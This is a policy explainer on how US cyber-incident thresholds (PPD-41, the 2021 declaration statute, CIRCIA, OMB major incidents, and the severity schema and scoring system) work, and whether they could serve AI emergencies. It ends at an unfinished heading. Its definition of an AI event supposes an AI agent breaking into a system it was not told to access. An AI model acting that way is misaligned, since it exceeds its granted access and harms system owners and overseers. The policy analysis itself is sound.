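# The US "significant cyber incident" threshold under PPD-41 as a template for AI emergencies

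## Three federal thresholds for cyber emergencies, and the question they raise for AI

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), signed by President Barack Obama on 26 July 2016, governs how US federal agencies work together when an incident on a computer network threatens serious harm to the country. Congress has since passed two related laws. The first, from 2021, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a significant incident, which opens a response fund. The second, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require many organisations that run power plants, hospitals and other critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government. PPD-41 does not mention artificial intelligence. If an AI system caused a national emergency, or enabled somebody else to cause one, what would make US agencies act together, and could the cyber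 rules be used for this purpose?

Cyber officials already deal with attacks that use AI. By 1 December 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had recently issued guidance on defending against hacking toolkits, such as ARTEX, in which AI agents do much of the work. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reported similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, all about familiar attacks that are now faster and reach further. In October, *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) cited avoidable errors at leading AI companies, along with attacks on industrial sites, as grounds for alarm.

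An *AI event* is an occurrence in which the behaviour, misuse, theft or failure of an AI system causes harm or threatens to. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers an AI agent breaking into a system it wasn't told to access, a criminal using a hacking toolkit against a hospital, a foreign intelligence service copying a company's most advanced model, and a model failing while a bank depends on it. An *AI emergency* is an AI event serious enough to need several federal agencies to act together at once. Most AI events will fall far short of this. If a chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, the company has to deal with it, and perhaps a regulator or a court.

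PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardizes the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems, data or the infrastructure they control. Some AI events fit this definition, as the theft of a model from a company's servers plainly would. Others may involve no damaged network.

Whether an event is an AI emergency depends on the response it calls for, but the definition does not specify who makes that judgement or on what evidence. A threshold has to specify both. US cyber policy does this in three ways, each for a different purpose, and the differences are hard to follow without knowing which agency does what.

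### Who does what in a cyber emergency

The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the official text of PPD-41, divides the federal response by task and gives each task its own lead agency. The tasks run in parallel.

The FBI, part of the Justice Department, leads threat response, which means pursuing whoever caused the incident. Its agents collect evidence at the affected entity (the organisation whose systems or operations the incident has hit), look for links with other incidents and try to identify who was responsible. The White House chose the Justice Department because a foreign state's involvement will often be at least a possibility in a significant incident. DHS leads asset response, which means helping victims with their systems. In 2016 it did this through an operations centre, the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center.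 CISA, which Congress created in 2018, now does this work. Its staff give technical help, deal with weaknesses and look for other organisations that may have the same ones. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, collecting and sharing what US agencies know about the threat.

The roles of the FBI and CISA are roughly like those of police and firefighters at an arson, and their needs can conflict. An investigator may want to preserve a compromised server as evidence, while its owner wants to wipe it and resume business. Under PPD-41, responders must balance investigation and national security against public safety and a quick return to normal.

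Each sector of critical infrastructure also has a federal department responsible for it, such as the Department of Energy for power and the Treasury for banks. PPD-41 calls these departments "sector-specific agencies"; the current term is "sector risk management agencies". When an incident hits a private company, the sector agency generally coordinates the government's effort to understand how the damage affects the company's operations. The company handles its own customer relations, legal matters and press statements, and federal responders generally defer to it on telling the public. When a federal agency is the victim, it must manage all of these consequences itself, as a fourth task alongside the other three.

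The White House sets policy through the National Security Council, which the President chairs. The Council works through a Principals Committee of department heads and a Deputies Committee below it. The Cyber Response Group, a standing committee, supports both and coordinates policy on significant cyber incidents. Under the White House's *Annex to Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-41* (2016), the President's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chairs the group. To respond to a particular incident, the agencies form a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG), which may also include companies, state governments or foreign partners. The Cyber UCG coordinates the agencies but does not command them. Each agency keeps its own legal powers and, unless agency heads agree otherwise, control of its own people and equipment.

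Congress created the White House post of National Cyber Director in January 2021, after PPD-41 was issued, so the directive gives the director no role. However, the Secretary of Homeland Security must now consult the director before declaring a significant incident. In September 2026, the director, Sean Cairncross, spoke about fitting CIRCIA's reporting rules to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

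This division of labour may change. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025), four people familiar with the matter expected the White House to re-examine PPD-41, including its lead agencies and coordination structures. They spoke anonymously and warned that some of the plans were fluid. By then the administration had also made deep cuts to cyberdefence and intelligence offices, some of which it reportedly meant to reverse. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) reported that the administration's cybersecurity strategy came out on 6 March 2026. As of early December 2026, the White House had published no replacement for PPD-41.

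### "Significant", "declared" and "substantial"

PPD-41 defines a *significant cyber incident* as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to certain national interests or to the American people, and this designation is meant to bring agencies together. The 2021 statute, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, is about money and allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to make a *declaration of a significant incident*. CIRCIA, also in Title 6, is about information and requires covered organisations to report a *substantial cyber incident*.

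| Threshold | Source | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant cyber incident | White House, PPD-41 (2016) | No named official. White House committees can order a Cyber UCG, and two or more agencies can request one | Agencies convene and coordinate their response |
| Declaration of a significant incident | U.S. Code, 2021 statute | The Secretary of Homeland Security, in person, after consulting the National Cyber Director | CISA coordinates asset response and money from a response fund becomes available |
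| Substantial cyber incident | U.S. Code, CIRCIA (2022) | CISA sets the criteria by rule, and the affected company applies them to its own case | The company must report to CISA |

The three thresholds are easy to confuse because their drafters reused the same words. PPD-41 and the 2021 statute both refer, in almost identical wording, to harm to national security interests, foreign relations or the economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Besides "substantial" incidents, CIRCIA also defines a "significant cyber incident" using the same list. An incident meets that definition only if the Secretary of Homeland Security "determines" that such harm is likely, a step that PPD-41 does not require.

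An incident can cross one threshold and miss the others. A declaration also requires a finding that resources other than the fund are probably inadequate, so a grave incident that agencies can handle within their ordinary budgets would be significant under PPD-41 but would not justify a declaration. A break-in confined to a national security system, such as a military command network, could lead agencies to form a Cyber UCG, but the 2021 statute excludes it. A mid-sized utility might well have to report a ransomware attack even if the attack caused no wider harm that would call for a joint federal group.

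The three thresholds also differ in how they treat danger that has not yet caused damage. PPD-41 covers incidents that "imminently" jeopardize a system, and the Secretary may declare an incident that is likely to occur imminently. CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident excludes cases where the danger to information or systems is imminent but not actual. Agencies could therefore meet about a near miss that CIRCIA did not require any company to report.

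The reporting duty is not yet in force either. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found that the final rule was still under White House review on 10 November 2026. Once the rule takes effect, a covered company will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

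PPD-41 has no procedure for declaring a cyber incident significant. Nobody signs a finding or issues a notice, and no deadlines take effect. The directive lists who can have a Cyber UCG formed, but it does not name an official to decide whether an incident meets the definition.

People often speak as if such a ruling existed. CISA's (2023) answers about the national response plan explained what the government does "when a significant cyber incident is determined". After the breach of SolarWinds, a company whose network software many agencies used, PubKGroup ran the headline *NSC Invokes 2016 Directive to Respond to SolarWinds Hack*, referring to the National Security Council. This shorthand does little harm, since the council's committees can order a Cyber UCG, but it suggests a formal legal step that belongs to the 2021 statute. Under that statute, the Secretary must publish a declaration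 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 72 hours, so the public can check there whether the Secretary has declared an incident. PPD-41 has no such requirement, and the public may learn that a Cyber UCG exists only if officials announce it.

### Before 2016

PPD-41 replaced an arrangement that had built up in layers. DHS's *Cyber Incident Annex* (2004), part of a general plan for national disasters, already provided for a National Cyber Response Coordination Group. This advisory body supplied expertise and recommendations to a separate incident management group, which the Secretary of Homeland Security could activate.

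President George W. Bush gave the coordination group a firmer basis in January 2008 through a top-secret directive, later partly declassified. Paragraph 13 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (2008) describes a group of senior representatives from the agencies that prevent, investigate or respond to cyber incidents. When an incident occurred, they would meet to coordinate their operations and share information. The paragraph has no severity test and no list of lead agencies by task. The directive set a low bar for a cyber incident by including attempts at unauthorised access. However, its definition was narrower than PPD-41's in that it covered only acts "without lawful authority", a condition PPD-41 does not impose.

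The terms "Significant Cyber Incident" and "Cyber Unified Coordination Group" (UCG) were in official use by 2010, six years before PPD-41. Both appear in the interim version of DHS's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2010), but with different meanings. An incident became significant when a national alert scale, running from 4 (guarded) up to 1 (severe), reached level 2, a more formal trigger than anything in the text of PPD-41. The Cyber UCG of 2010 was a standing body with a DHS chair. Its senior officials met at least four times a year and its staff met monthly. The Cyber UCG of 2016 was instead a temporary group for a single incident. E&E News' *White House moves to finish national cyberattack recovery plan* called it a new committee, although the 2010 plan had already used the name for the standing body.

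DHS wrote in the 2010 plan that its Cyber UCG replaced the older coordination group. But the plan never got beyond its interim version, and the paragraph of the 2008 directive that described the older group was never rescinded.

The plan was also unclear about who would be in charge. DHS was to coordinate the national response, but this did not include directing other agencies. The FBI had to clear only part of its investigative work with the DHS operations centre. The lead and supporting agencies could change from one phase of an incident to the next. Dix (2015), in *What happens if we experience a cyber event with national impact*, asked whether DHS, the FBI, the Defense Department or the National Security Council would be in charge, and concluded that nobody could say because the only plan was a draft that had sat at the White House since 2010.

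Dix wrote a few months after the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which intruders wiped the film studio's computers and published its internal emails. That December, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea. A foreign state had attacked a private company that ran no power grid or bank. The 2008 directive put DHS in the lead for defending federal systems, but its declassified text offers private victims little beyond support for their own response.

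The breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which became public in June 2015, was on paper the easier case, because the victim was a federal agency and DHS therefore had the lead. It also did more damage to the government itself, because the intruders took the forms on which applicants for security clearances give details of their lives. The law firm Hunton described PPD-41 as coming soon after that breach and the hacking of more than 700,000 accounts at the Internal Revenue Service.

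The general complaint behind the directive is easier to establish than the influence of these particular breaches. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, described that complaint when she presented PPD-41 in July 2016. Inside Defense's *White House issues new cyber incident response directive* quotes her prepared remarks, in which she said companies and citizens kept asking, "who do I call for help?" In response, the administration assigned a lead agency to each task and ordered DHS and the Justice Department to keep an up-to-date public list of contacts. A footnote in PPD-41 also superseded paragraph 13 of the 2008 directive, and with it the old coordination group.

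## The 2016 directive: what counts as significant and who convenes the response

PPD-41 sorts events in two steps. If an event counts as a cyber incident, however small, the federal agencies responding to it must divide the work in a set way. If the incident is also significant, named agencies lead each part of that work, and they may have to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG). An event's classification depends heavily on how officials read a few phrases in the two definitions.

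### What counts as a cyber incident

The definition covers an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network". A fault that shuts down a telephone company's routers occurs on a network. An intruder who opens a power company's circuit breakers from abroad acts through one, and the harm falls on electrical equipment and the people who need it. The definition does not cover an employee who photographs secret papers, and it probably does not cover someone who copies files from a computer with no network connection.

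The event must also be one that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, data, or "physical or virtual infrastructure" under computer control. In security engineering, those three terms mean that data and systems are unaltered, closed to outsiders and working when people need them. To jeopardize something is to endanger it, so the definition does not require damage. An intruder who has gained control of a water plant's pumps and left them alone has already put the plant in actual jeopardy. "Imminently" covers danger that is about to arise, although PPD-41 does not specify how soon.

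A second sentence widens the definition again. A cyber incident "may include a vulnerability" in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation, if a "threat source" could exploit it. Agencies can therefore treat a flaw in widely used software as a cyber incident before anybody has attacked it. This is hard to reconcile with the definition's first sentence, because a flaw is not an event, and a flaw that somebody might exploit one day is not an imminent danger. The word "may" lets officials decide which vulnerabilities count, since nearly every piece of software in the country would qualify if they all did.

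Neither definition requires an attacker or intent. The preamble lists "malicious activity, malfunction, human error, and acts of nature" as the dangers facing networked infrastructure. It creates no duties, but the definition fits it by using the neutral word "event" and dropping the 2008 directive's condition "without lawful authority", which the federal information security statute still has. A careless software update that stopped hospital computers would qualify, even if the engineer was authorized to send it.

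Much of the rest of the directive, however, is plainly designed to deal with an adversary. Threat response mostly means gathering evidence, identifying a culprit and disrupting their activity. After an accident, the FBI's role would largely be to rule out an attack.

### What makes an incident significant

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident is significant if it is "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to at least one of six interests. Three concern the country as a whole: its economy, its national security and its relations with other states. The other three concern the American people: their health and safety, their civil liberties and public confidence.

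Harm need only be "likely", so officials don't have to wait for it to happen, but PPD-41 doesn't say how probable it must be. The harm must also be "demonstrable", which excludes pure speculation but sets no minimum number of deaths, dollars lost or customers without power. Read literally, the definition would cover a small but measurable loss of public confidence after vandals defaced a county website. The White House almost certainly did not intend that, since the preamble leaves the "vast majority" of cyber incidents to existing policies. The federal severity scale, which runs from 0 to 5, partly makes up for the lack of a minimum by classing incidents at level 3 and above as significant.

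The six interests in the definition do not include the victim's own. The preamble mentions incidents with "significant impacts on an entity", and agencies weigh the risk to the entity when they decide how much help to send. But ransomware could bankrupt a furniture maker without meeting the definition of a significant cyber incident.

Officials may add up the harm from a "group of related cyber incidents". If intruders disable the control systems of eighty small water companies, the combined effect could threaten public health across a region, even though each case might be a local problem. PPD-41 does not define "related". A common culprit would presumably be enough, and perhaps a common flaw or supplier would be too. Including flaws and suppliers matters most in the first few days, when officials may know that the same product failed everywhere but not whether anyone caused the failures,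 or who.

### The routes to a Cyber UCG

| What starts it | Who has a choice |
|---|---|
| An order from the Principals Committee, the Deputies Committee or the Cyber Response Group | Each of the three bodies can decide whether to give the order |
| A request from two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group, including relevant sector agencies | The agencies can decide whether to ask. Once they have asked, a group must form |
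| A significant cyber incident at an operator on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list of potentially catastrophic infrastructure | Nobody, once the incident is significant |

PPD-41 gives nobody a veto over a request, so two agencies can have a coordination group formed even if the others think it unnecessary. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists the usual members of the Cyber Response Group. They include the departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the main intelligence agencies. Commerce now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for the water sector, are not on the list,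 but both can join a request as sector agencies. The annex lists the FBI separately from its parent, the Justice Department, and neither the annex nor the directive makes clear whether they would count as two agencies.

The mandatory route applies to listed operators, which PPD-41 describes as those where a cyber incident might well have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on health, safety, the economy or national security. The directive does not name the list, but its wording matches section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which Obama signed in February 2013 and which told the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify such infrastructure. Officials consider the worst case in advance, when they decide which operators to list. An actual incident at a listed operator only has to be significant, not catastrophic, for agencies to have to form a group.

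Somebody still has to decide that the incident is significant. The directive names no official to do this and sets no deadline, so agencies that did not want to convene could conclude that demonstrable harm was not yet likely. The two discretionary routes, an order or a request, have the opposite weakness. Because the White House made a Cyber UCG the main way to coordinate agencies in a significant cyber incident, using either route implies that somebody thinks the incident meets the definition, but nobody has to record the reasons.

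### "Major incidents" at federal agencies

Under the annex, a cyber incident at a federal agency is also automatically significant if it meets the threshold for a "major incident" set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to tell Congress about each major incident and leaves OMB to define the term.

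The Office of Management and Budget's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) sets the current test for a major incident. An incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to the same six interests that PPD-41 protects, and a breach of personal information is major if the compromise of that information is likely to cause such harm. These criteria add very little to PPD-41's test because they share its wording. The guidance does add a numerical threshold, requiring an agency to find that a major incident has occurred whenever someone without authority has seen, copied out, altered or deleted the personal information of 100,000 or more people.

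This gives federal victims a clear threshold that private victims do not have. Stealing 100,000 home addresses from a federal agency is a significant cyber incident, regardless of the consequences. If someone steals the same addresses from a shoe retailer, officials have to judge whether the theft is likely to harm the economy, public confidence or another of the six interests, and they may well decide that it is not.

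The major incident test also has designated decision-makers. The affected agency's chief information officer and chief information security officer analyse the incident with the people who run the system, and the senior privacy official joins them if personal information is involved. They may consult OMB and CISA, and the agency must tell both within one hour of its decision. It must notify Congress and its own inspector general within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident occurred. If the incident is a breach, the agency must also send Congress a further report within 30 days of discovering it. CISA has ten days to tell other agencies how far the incident reaches and what they should do about it.

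The one-hour clock starts when the agency makes its decision, not when it discovers the intrusion. OMB expects that decision to take some time, so slow deliberation doesn't break the one-hour rule. But a separate rule requires agencies to report to CISA any event they have investigated for 72 hours without establishing its cause or whether it was malicious.

An agency's finding that an incident is major establishes that it is significant, but does not by itself create a Cyber UCG. The Office of Management and Budget wrote that a major incident triggers PPD-41's coordination mechanisms and "potentially" requires action from a Cyber UCG. Unless the victim is on the Secretary's list, a group forms only if a committee orders it or two agencies request it.

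OMB wrote this guidance for fiscal year 2025, but it still seems to apply because the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement in early July 2026. In March 2026, OMB also directed inspectors general to reuse the 2025 metrics for their yearly security evaluations, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). This is weaker evidence because the metrics are a separate document.

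The guidance does not apply to national security systems. For those, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) ordered new reporting rules on 12 June. The director of the National Security Agency had 60 days to recommend the rules, including thresholds for the incidents that agencies must report. The memorandum rescinded two earlier presidential documents by name, and PPD-41 was not one of them.

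### Who leads, and what leading means

Agencies must carry out threat response, asset response and intelligence support in any cyber incident they respond to, but only significant incidents have formal lead agencies. In 2016, DHS worked through its operations centre, the FBI through the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center.

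All three jobs are wider than their names suggest. Threat response includes "developing and executing courses of action to mitigate the immediate threat" as well as collecting evidence for a trial. Asset responders have to help the affected organisation and also consider how a failure might spread through a sector or region. Intelligence support includes identifying gaps in the government's knowledge and building the ability to weaken an adversary's capabilities.

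The FBI's and DHS's jobs also overlap by design. The FBI looks for additional victims and DHS looks for organisations that could be attacked next, which may mean contacting the same companies. Both talk to the victim and must promptly share what they learn. Their field staff may work side by side at the victim's premises.

Different officials lead the response on the government's most sensitive networks. The Secretary of Defense handles both threat and asset response on the Defense Department's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same on the intelligence agencies' networks. Other agencies support them.

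Under PPD-41, a lead agency coordinates the other agencies working on its line of effort and keeps their work aligned with the rest of the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. If the lead agency thinks the response needs more people, money or authority than that group has, it takes a recommendation to the Cyber Response Group.

### The five principles and the victim's control over disclosure

Five principles govern the federal response to every cyber incident, significant or not. One is *shared responsibility*, which means that individuals, companies and government all have a part in protecting the country. Another, *risk-based response*, bases the amount of federal help on an assessment of the danger. Under *unity of governmental effort*, whichever agency first learns of an incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. *Enabling restoration and recovery* means that responders must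 balance investigating the incident with getting the victim back to normal.

The remaining principle, *respecting affected entities*, has the most practical effect. Responders must safeguard the details of the incident, people's privacy and civil liberties, and sensitive company information. They also "generally will defer" to the victim on notifying other affected companies and the public. For example, if intruders reach a software supplier's customers through the supplier, federal responders will ordinarily leave it to the supplier to tell those customers.

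The White House had reason to give victims this control. PPD-41 does not oblige any company to report an incident or let investigators in, and companies would be slower to call the FBI if they expected it to publicise the incident. But other affected companies may lose days in which they could have protected themselves. The principle also conflicts with asset response, because CISA's staff are supposed to identify organisations at risk, which is awkward when the victim wants silence.

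The word "generally" allows exceptions to the principle. When a public statement would serve a "significant Federal Government interest", responders must coordinate their approach with the victim "to the extent possible", but they do not need its consent. The principle also does not stop CISA from warning the public about a flaw without identifying the victims.

### What the group does and cannot do

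In the annex, the White House gave a Cyber UCG six tasks:

1. coordinate the response in line with the five principles;
2. make sure that all the appropriate agencies take part, including the sector agencies;
3. coordinate the planning and the work of response and recovery, including contact with other countries and other sectors;
4. help its members share information and intelligence quickly;
5. coordinate accurate and consistent communication with victims and, where appropriate, the public;
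6. form a combined group with whoever is managing any physical damage.

The sixth would apply if an attack on a dam's controls flooded a town. The agencies handling the flood would work under the National Response Framework, the government's general plan for disasters. Their group would merge with the cyber response group so that the people repairing the controls and the people running the evacuation planned together.

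Agencies keep their own legal powers, so the group's tasks are all coordination. The group has no budget and no power over private companies. Agency heads may agree to lend each other people or equipment, for instance under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency pay another for services.

Under PPD-41, the agency that owns a hacked federal system decides when to restart it, even if the incident has affected other agencies or services to the public. In those wider cases, OMB and the lead agencies for threat and asset response must give the owner a joint written recommendation, which the owner can disregard.

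This arrangement is quick to set up because no agency has to surrender authority before work can start. It works less well when two agencies disagree and both have a good case. The Cyber Response Group must resolve any issue that a Cyber UCG refers to it, and it can make recommendations to the Deputies Committee when it needs higher guidance. That process may be slow when engineers need an answer the same day.

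Each regular participant in the Cyber Response Group, and each sector agency, had 90 days from July 2016 to write *enhanced coordination procedures*, its surge plan for a significant cyber incident that exceeds its normal capacity. When an agency activates the plan, it brings in dedicated leaders, extra staff, working space and communications, and notifies the Cyber Response Group. The procedures must also name a trained senior executive to oversee the agency's part in any Cyber UCG. A sector agency must name one for each of its sectors, which for DHS meant ten at the time.

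That list of sectors may change. The administration planned to re-examine the current policy on protecting critical infrastructure, NSM-22, alongside PPD-41, as Nextgov/FCW reported.

### How a group ends

Under the annex, a Cyber UCG must dissolve when threat and asset response no longer require enhanced coordination procedures, or when managing the rest of the federal response no longer takes more than one agency. Neither condition depends on whether the victim has recovered or the FBI has caught anyone. The annex sets no maximum duration and does not name an official to decide whether the conditions are met, so a group could stay in place after most of its work was done.

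When a group dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must order a review of how that group performed, with a report due to the Cyber Response Group within 30 days. Agencies must then change their plans and procedures where the report shows a need. The annex does not require a review if agencies never form a group, even if they handle a significant cyber incident badly.

### An invented case

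Under PPD-41, federal agencies can respond to a cyber incident without anyone deciding that it is significant. Suppose a company supplies medication software to 200 hospitals in nine states. Ransomware locks its servers, and its head of security calls the nearest FBI office. The servers are unavailable, so this is a cyber incident, and the FBI must quickly tell the other relevant agencies. These are CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the sector agency for healthcare. The company accepts their help, although PPD-41 does not oblige it to. FBI agents copy evidence while CISA's staff look for how the intruders got in. Intelligence analysts check whether they have seen this gang before, and HHS tries to find out how many hospitals can still dispense drugs.

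By Tuesday, nurses are working from paper charts and several hospitals are sending ambulances elsewhere. CISA finds that the intruders got in through a flaw in a remote-access product, and two smaller suppliers report the same attack. Officials can now treat the three attacks as a group of related incidents, and there is little doubt about the harm to public health. The company is not on the Secretary's list of operators where an attack could be catastrophic, so the agencies do not have to convene. DHS and HHS request a Cyber UCG anyway, and their request is enough to form one. If the victim had been a large grid operator on the list, the agencies would have had to form a group as soon as the incident was significant, even without a request.

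The FBI, CISA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and HHS join the group, and the company sends its head of security. HHS cannot handle calls from 200 hospitals with its usual staff, so it activates its enhanced coordination procedures. On Wednesday the FBI asks the company to leave two servers untouched for another day, but the company wants to rebuild them at once. The group can suggest a compromise, such as copying the disks overnight, but it cannot order the company to wait. If the company refused, the FBI would have to rely on its ordinary legal powers. The group also cannot decide whether the company pays the ransom, and PPD-41 has no rule on ransom payments.

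The company wants to say nothing until Friday. Some of its customers are clinics that do not yet know intruders may have reached their systems, and responders would normally leave it to the company to tell them. CISA publishes a warning about the remote-access product without naming the company. On Thursday, with patients in danger, officials decide that the government has a significant interest in speaking publicly. They show the company a draft, change two sentences at its request and release the statement over its objections to the rest.

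On Friday the investigators discover that the intruders also copied the records of 130,000 patients, which the company held for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department must treat this as a major incident. It must tell CISA and OMB within an hour of making that determination and notify Congress within seven days. The finding would have made the attack significant even if officials had not already regarded it as such. The department had also shut down a pharmacy system of its own that the attack had damaged. Because veterans depend on that system, OMB, the FBI and DHS jointly recommend when to restart it, and the department decides.

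Three weeks later the hospitals have their software back and CISA's staff have gone home. The FBI is still looking for the gang and may be for years, but it doesn't need the other agencies for that, so the Unified Coordination Group dissolves. The chair of the Cyber Response Group orders a review, which finds that HHS first heard about the diverted ambulances from television news because its list of hospital contacts was out of date. HHS has to correct its procedures. The report goes to the Cyber Response Group, but the annex does not require anyone to show it to the hospitals.

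## The severity scale and scoring system, 2016 to 2018

In the hospital case, officials could hardly doubt the harm to public health. They usually have less evidence. They may know that intruders are inside a company's network but not what the intruders want, or that a service has failed but not for how long. To turn "likely to result in demonstrable harm" into a grade that every agency understands, officials use their judgement to place the incident on a six-level scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which the White House released with PPD-41. DHS also built a scoring system that calculates a number between 0 and 100 for an individual incident. The scale and the scoring system are easy to confuse because they share the same level names.

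### The six levels

DHS set out the scale in the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016. Agencies were to use it to agree on how severe an incident was, how urgently to respond, how senior the coordinating officials should be and how much to invest in the response. Levels 1 to 4 all refer to public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations and civil liberties, and levels 1 to 3 also refer to public confidence.

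| Level | Name | Wording in the 2016 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | "Poses an imminent threat" to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, national government security or the lives of US citizens |
| 4 | Severe | "Likely to result in a significant impact" on any of the interests except public confidence |
| 3 | High | "Likely to result in a demonstrable impact" on any of the six |
| 2 | Medium | "May impact" any of the six |
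| 1 | Low | "Unlikely to impact" any of the six |
| 0 | Baseline | "Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event" |

Level 3 is the threshold for a significant cyber incident because its description repeats PPD-41's test almost word for word, with "impact" in place of "harm". DHS also said explicitly that an incident rated 3 or higher counts as significant. Confusingly, the word "significant" appears only in the description of level 4.

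An incident moves from level 2 to level 3 only if its impact is likely, rather than just possible, and demonstrable. Officials who see a one-in-ten chance of a disastrous blackout would therefore seem to be limited to level 2. But level 5, the top of the scale, requires an "imminent threat" rather than a likely impact, so the same officials could choose it if they thought the intruders were about to act.

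Officials could reasonably score the intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, at different levels. In January 2024 Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, told a House committee that such groups were burrowing into critical infrastructure to prepare for destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. Those attacks would do enormous harm, but the crisis or conflict might never come. An official could defend level 2 by arguing that harm was only possible, or a higher level by arguing that the intrusions were already harming national security.

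DHS printed the scale beside the one the Federal Emergency Management Agency uses for its disaster coordination centre, to show how cyber and physical emergencies correspond. The two scales run in opposite directions. Level 1 on the disaster scale is a catastrophe too large for any level of government to handle, and corresponds to level 5 on the cyber scale. If a cyberattack causes a physical disaster such as a flood, responders will have to specify which scale they are using.

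### What the attacker did and what the attacker wanted

The schema has two more columns to help officials choose a level. One, *observed actions*, describes how far an attacker has got. *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists four stages: preparation, engagement, presence and effect. An attacker who studies a company's staff online is preparing, and one who sends them a malicious email has engaged. An attacker who gets inside the network has a presence, and one who makes data disappear or machines stop has had an effect. The 2016 plan puts effect beside the top of the scale, presence beside the upper middle and engagement lower down.

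The other column, *intended consequence*, covers what the attacker was trying to achieve, from defacing a website to causing physical damage. Intent is much harder to establish. An intruder on a power company's network might be after customers' bank details or learning how to open the circuit breakers, and the evidence could look the same for weeks. PPD-41 also covers accidents, which have no intended consequence.

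According to a note under the schema, officials should consider the scope and scale of an incident as well as the two columns when they set its level. If a criminal destroys the data of one small firm, the incident does not reach the upper levels just because it had an effect.

Under the 2016 plan, the lead agencies' three centres grade a potentially significant incident together. DHS and the sector agencies may also consult companies and industry groups. For example, a power company can explain that losing one control room matters little because a second can take over. DHS expected such assessments to inform its own rating.

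### How the scoring system works

The National Cyber Incident Scoring System was in place by the end of 2016, when DHS recommended it to companies as a repeatable way to estimate risk. Federal civilian agencies provide information for the scoring whenever they report an incident. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since April 2017, an agency must report within one hour of its security team identifying a possible compromise. CISA then has another hour to reply with a tracking number and a risk rating.

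The rating draws on eight inputs:

- **Functional impact** measures the damage to services, from none to the loss of a critical system.
- **Observed activity** covers what the attacker has done and follows the same kind of stages as the schema.
- **Location of observed activity** runs from level 1, the outer edge of the office network, to level 7, safety systems such as fire suppression.
- **Actor characterization** is the type of attacker, if anyone knows it.
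- **Information impact** covers lost, stolen or destroyed information, including passwords that open core systems.
- **Recoverability** runs from a predictable recovery with existing resources to no possible recovery, as when stolen secrets are already public.
- **Cross-sector dependency** reflects DHS analysis of the links between sectors.
- **Potential impact** estimates the national effect if the victim lost all service.

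The reporting agency reports the incident's functional impact, location, information impact and recoverability. CISA independently assesses the actor, cross-sector dependency and potential impact, and bases its rating of observed activity on the method of attack, if known.

The score does not depend on how many people an incident affects. Agencies must report the number of systems, records and users affected, but none of the eight scoring categories counts them. The theft of personal data also ranks near the bottom of the list of information impacts, well below the theft of core passwords. The theft of 200,000 people's records from a federal agency might therefore get a modest score, even though the Office of Management and Budget's 100,000-person rule would automatically make it a major incident, and so a significant one.

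The calculation itself is simple. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), it is a weighted arithmetic mean. Each option in a category has a value, and each category has a weight. CISA multiplies the value of the chosen option by the category's weight and adds up the results. In general form:

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Each x is the value of the chosen option, and each w is the weight of its category. If every option's value is between 0 and 100, the score must be too.

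The score puts the incident in one of seven colour-coded priority bands. Five of them match levels 1 to 5 of the schema: Low (green), Medium (yellow), High (orange), Severe (red) and Emergency (black). The other two split the schema's level 0 into negligible (white) and minor (blue) events.

The federal settings are harder to determine. The *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* from US-CERT, the DHS computer emergency team now part of CISA, lets anyone try the method. But US-CERT warns that the demo's settings are notional and differ from the government's, so an outsider cannot use the demo to check a federal rating. US-CERT also recommends that organisations choose options and values to suit their own risks, which means two organisations could score the same attack differently.

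### A worked score for a power company

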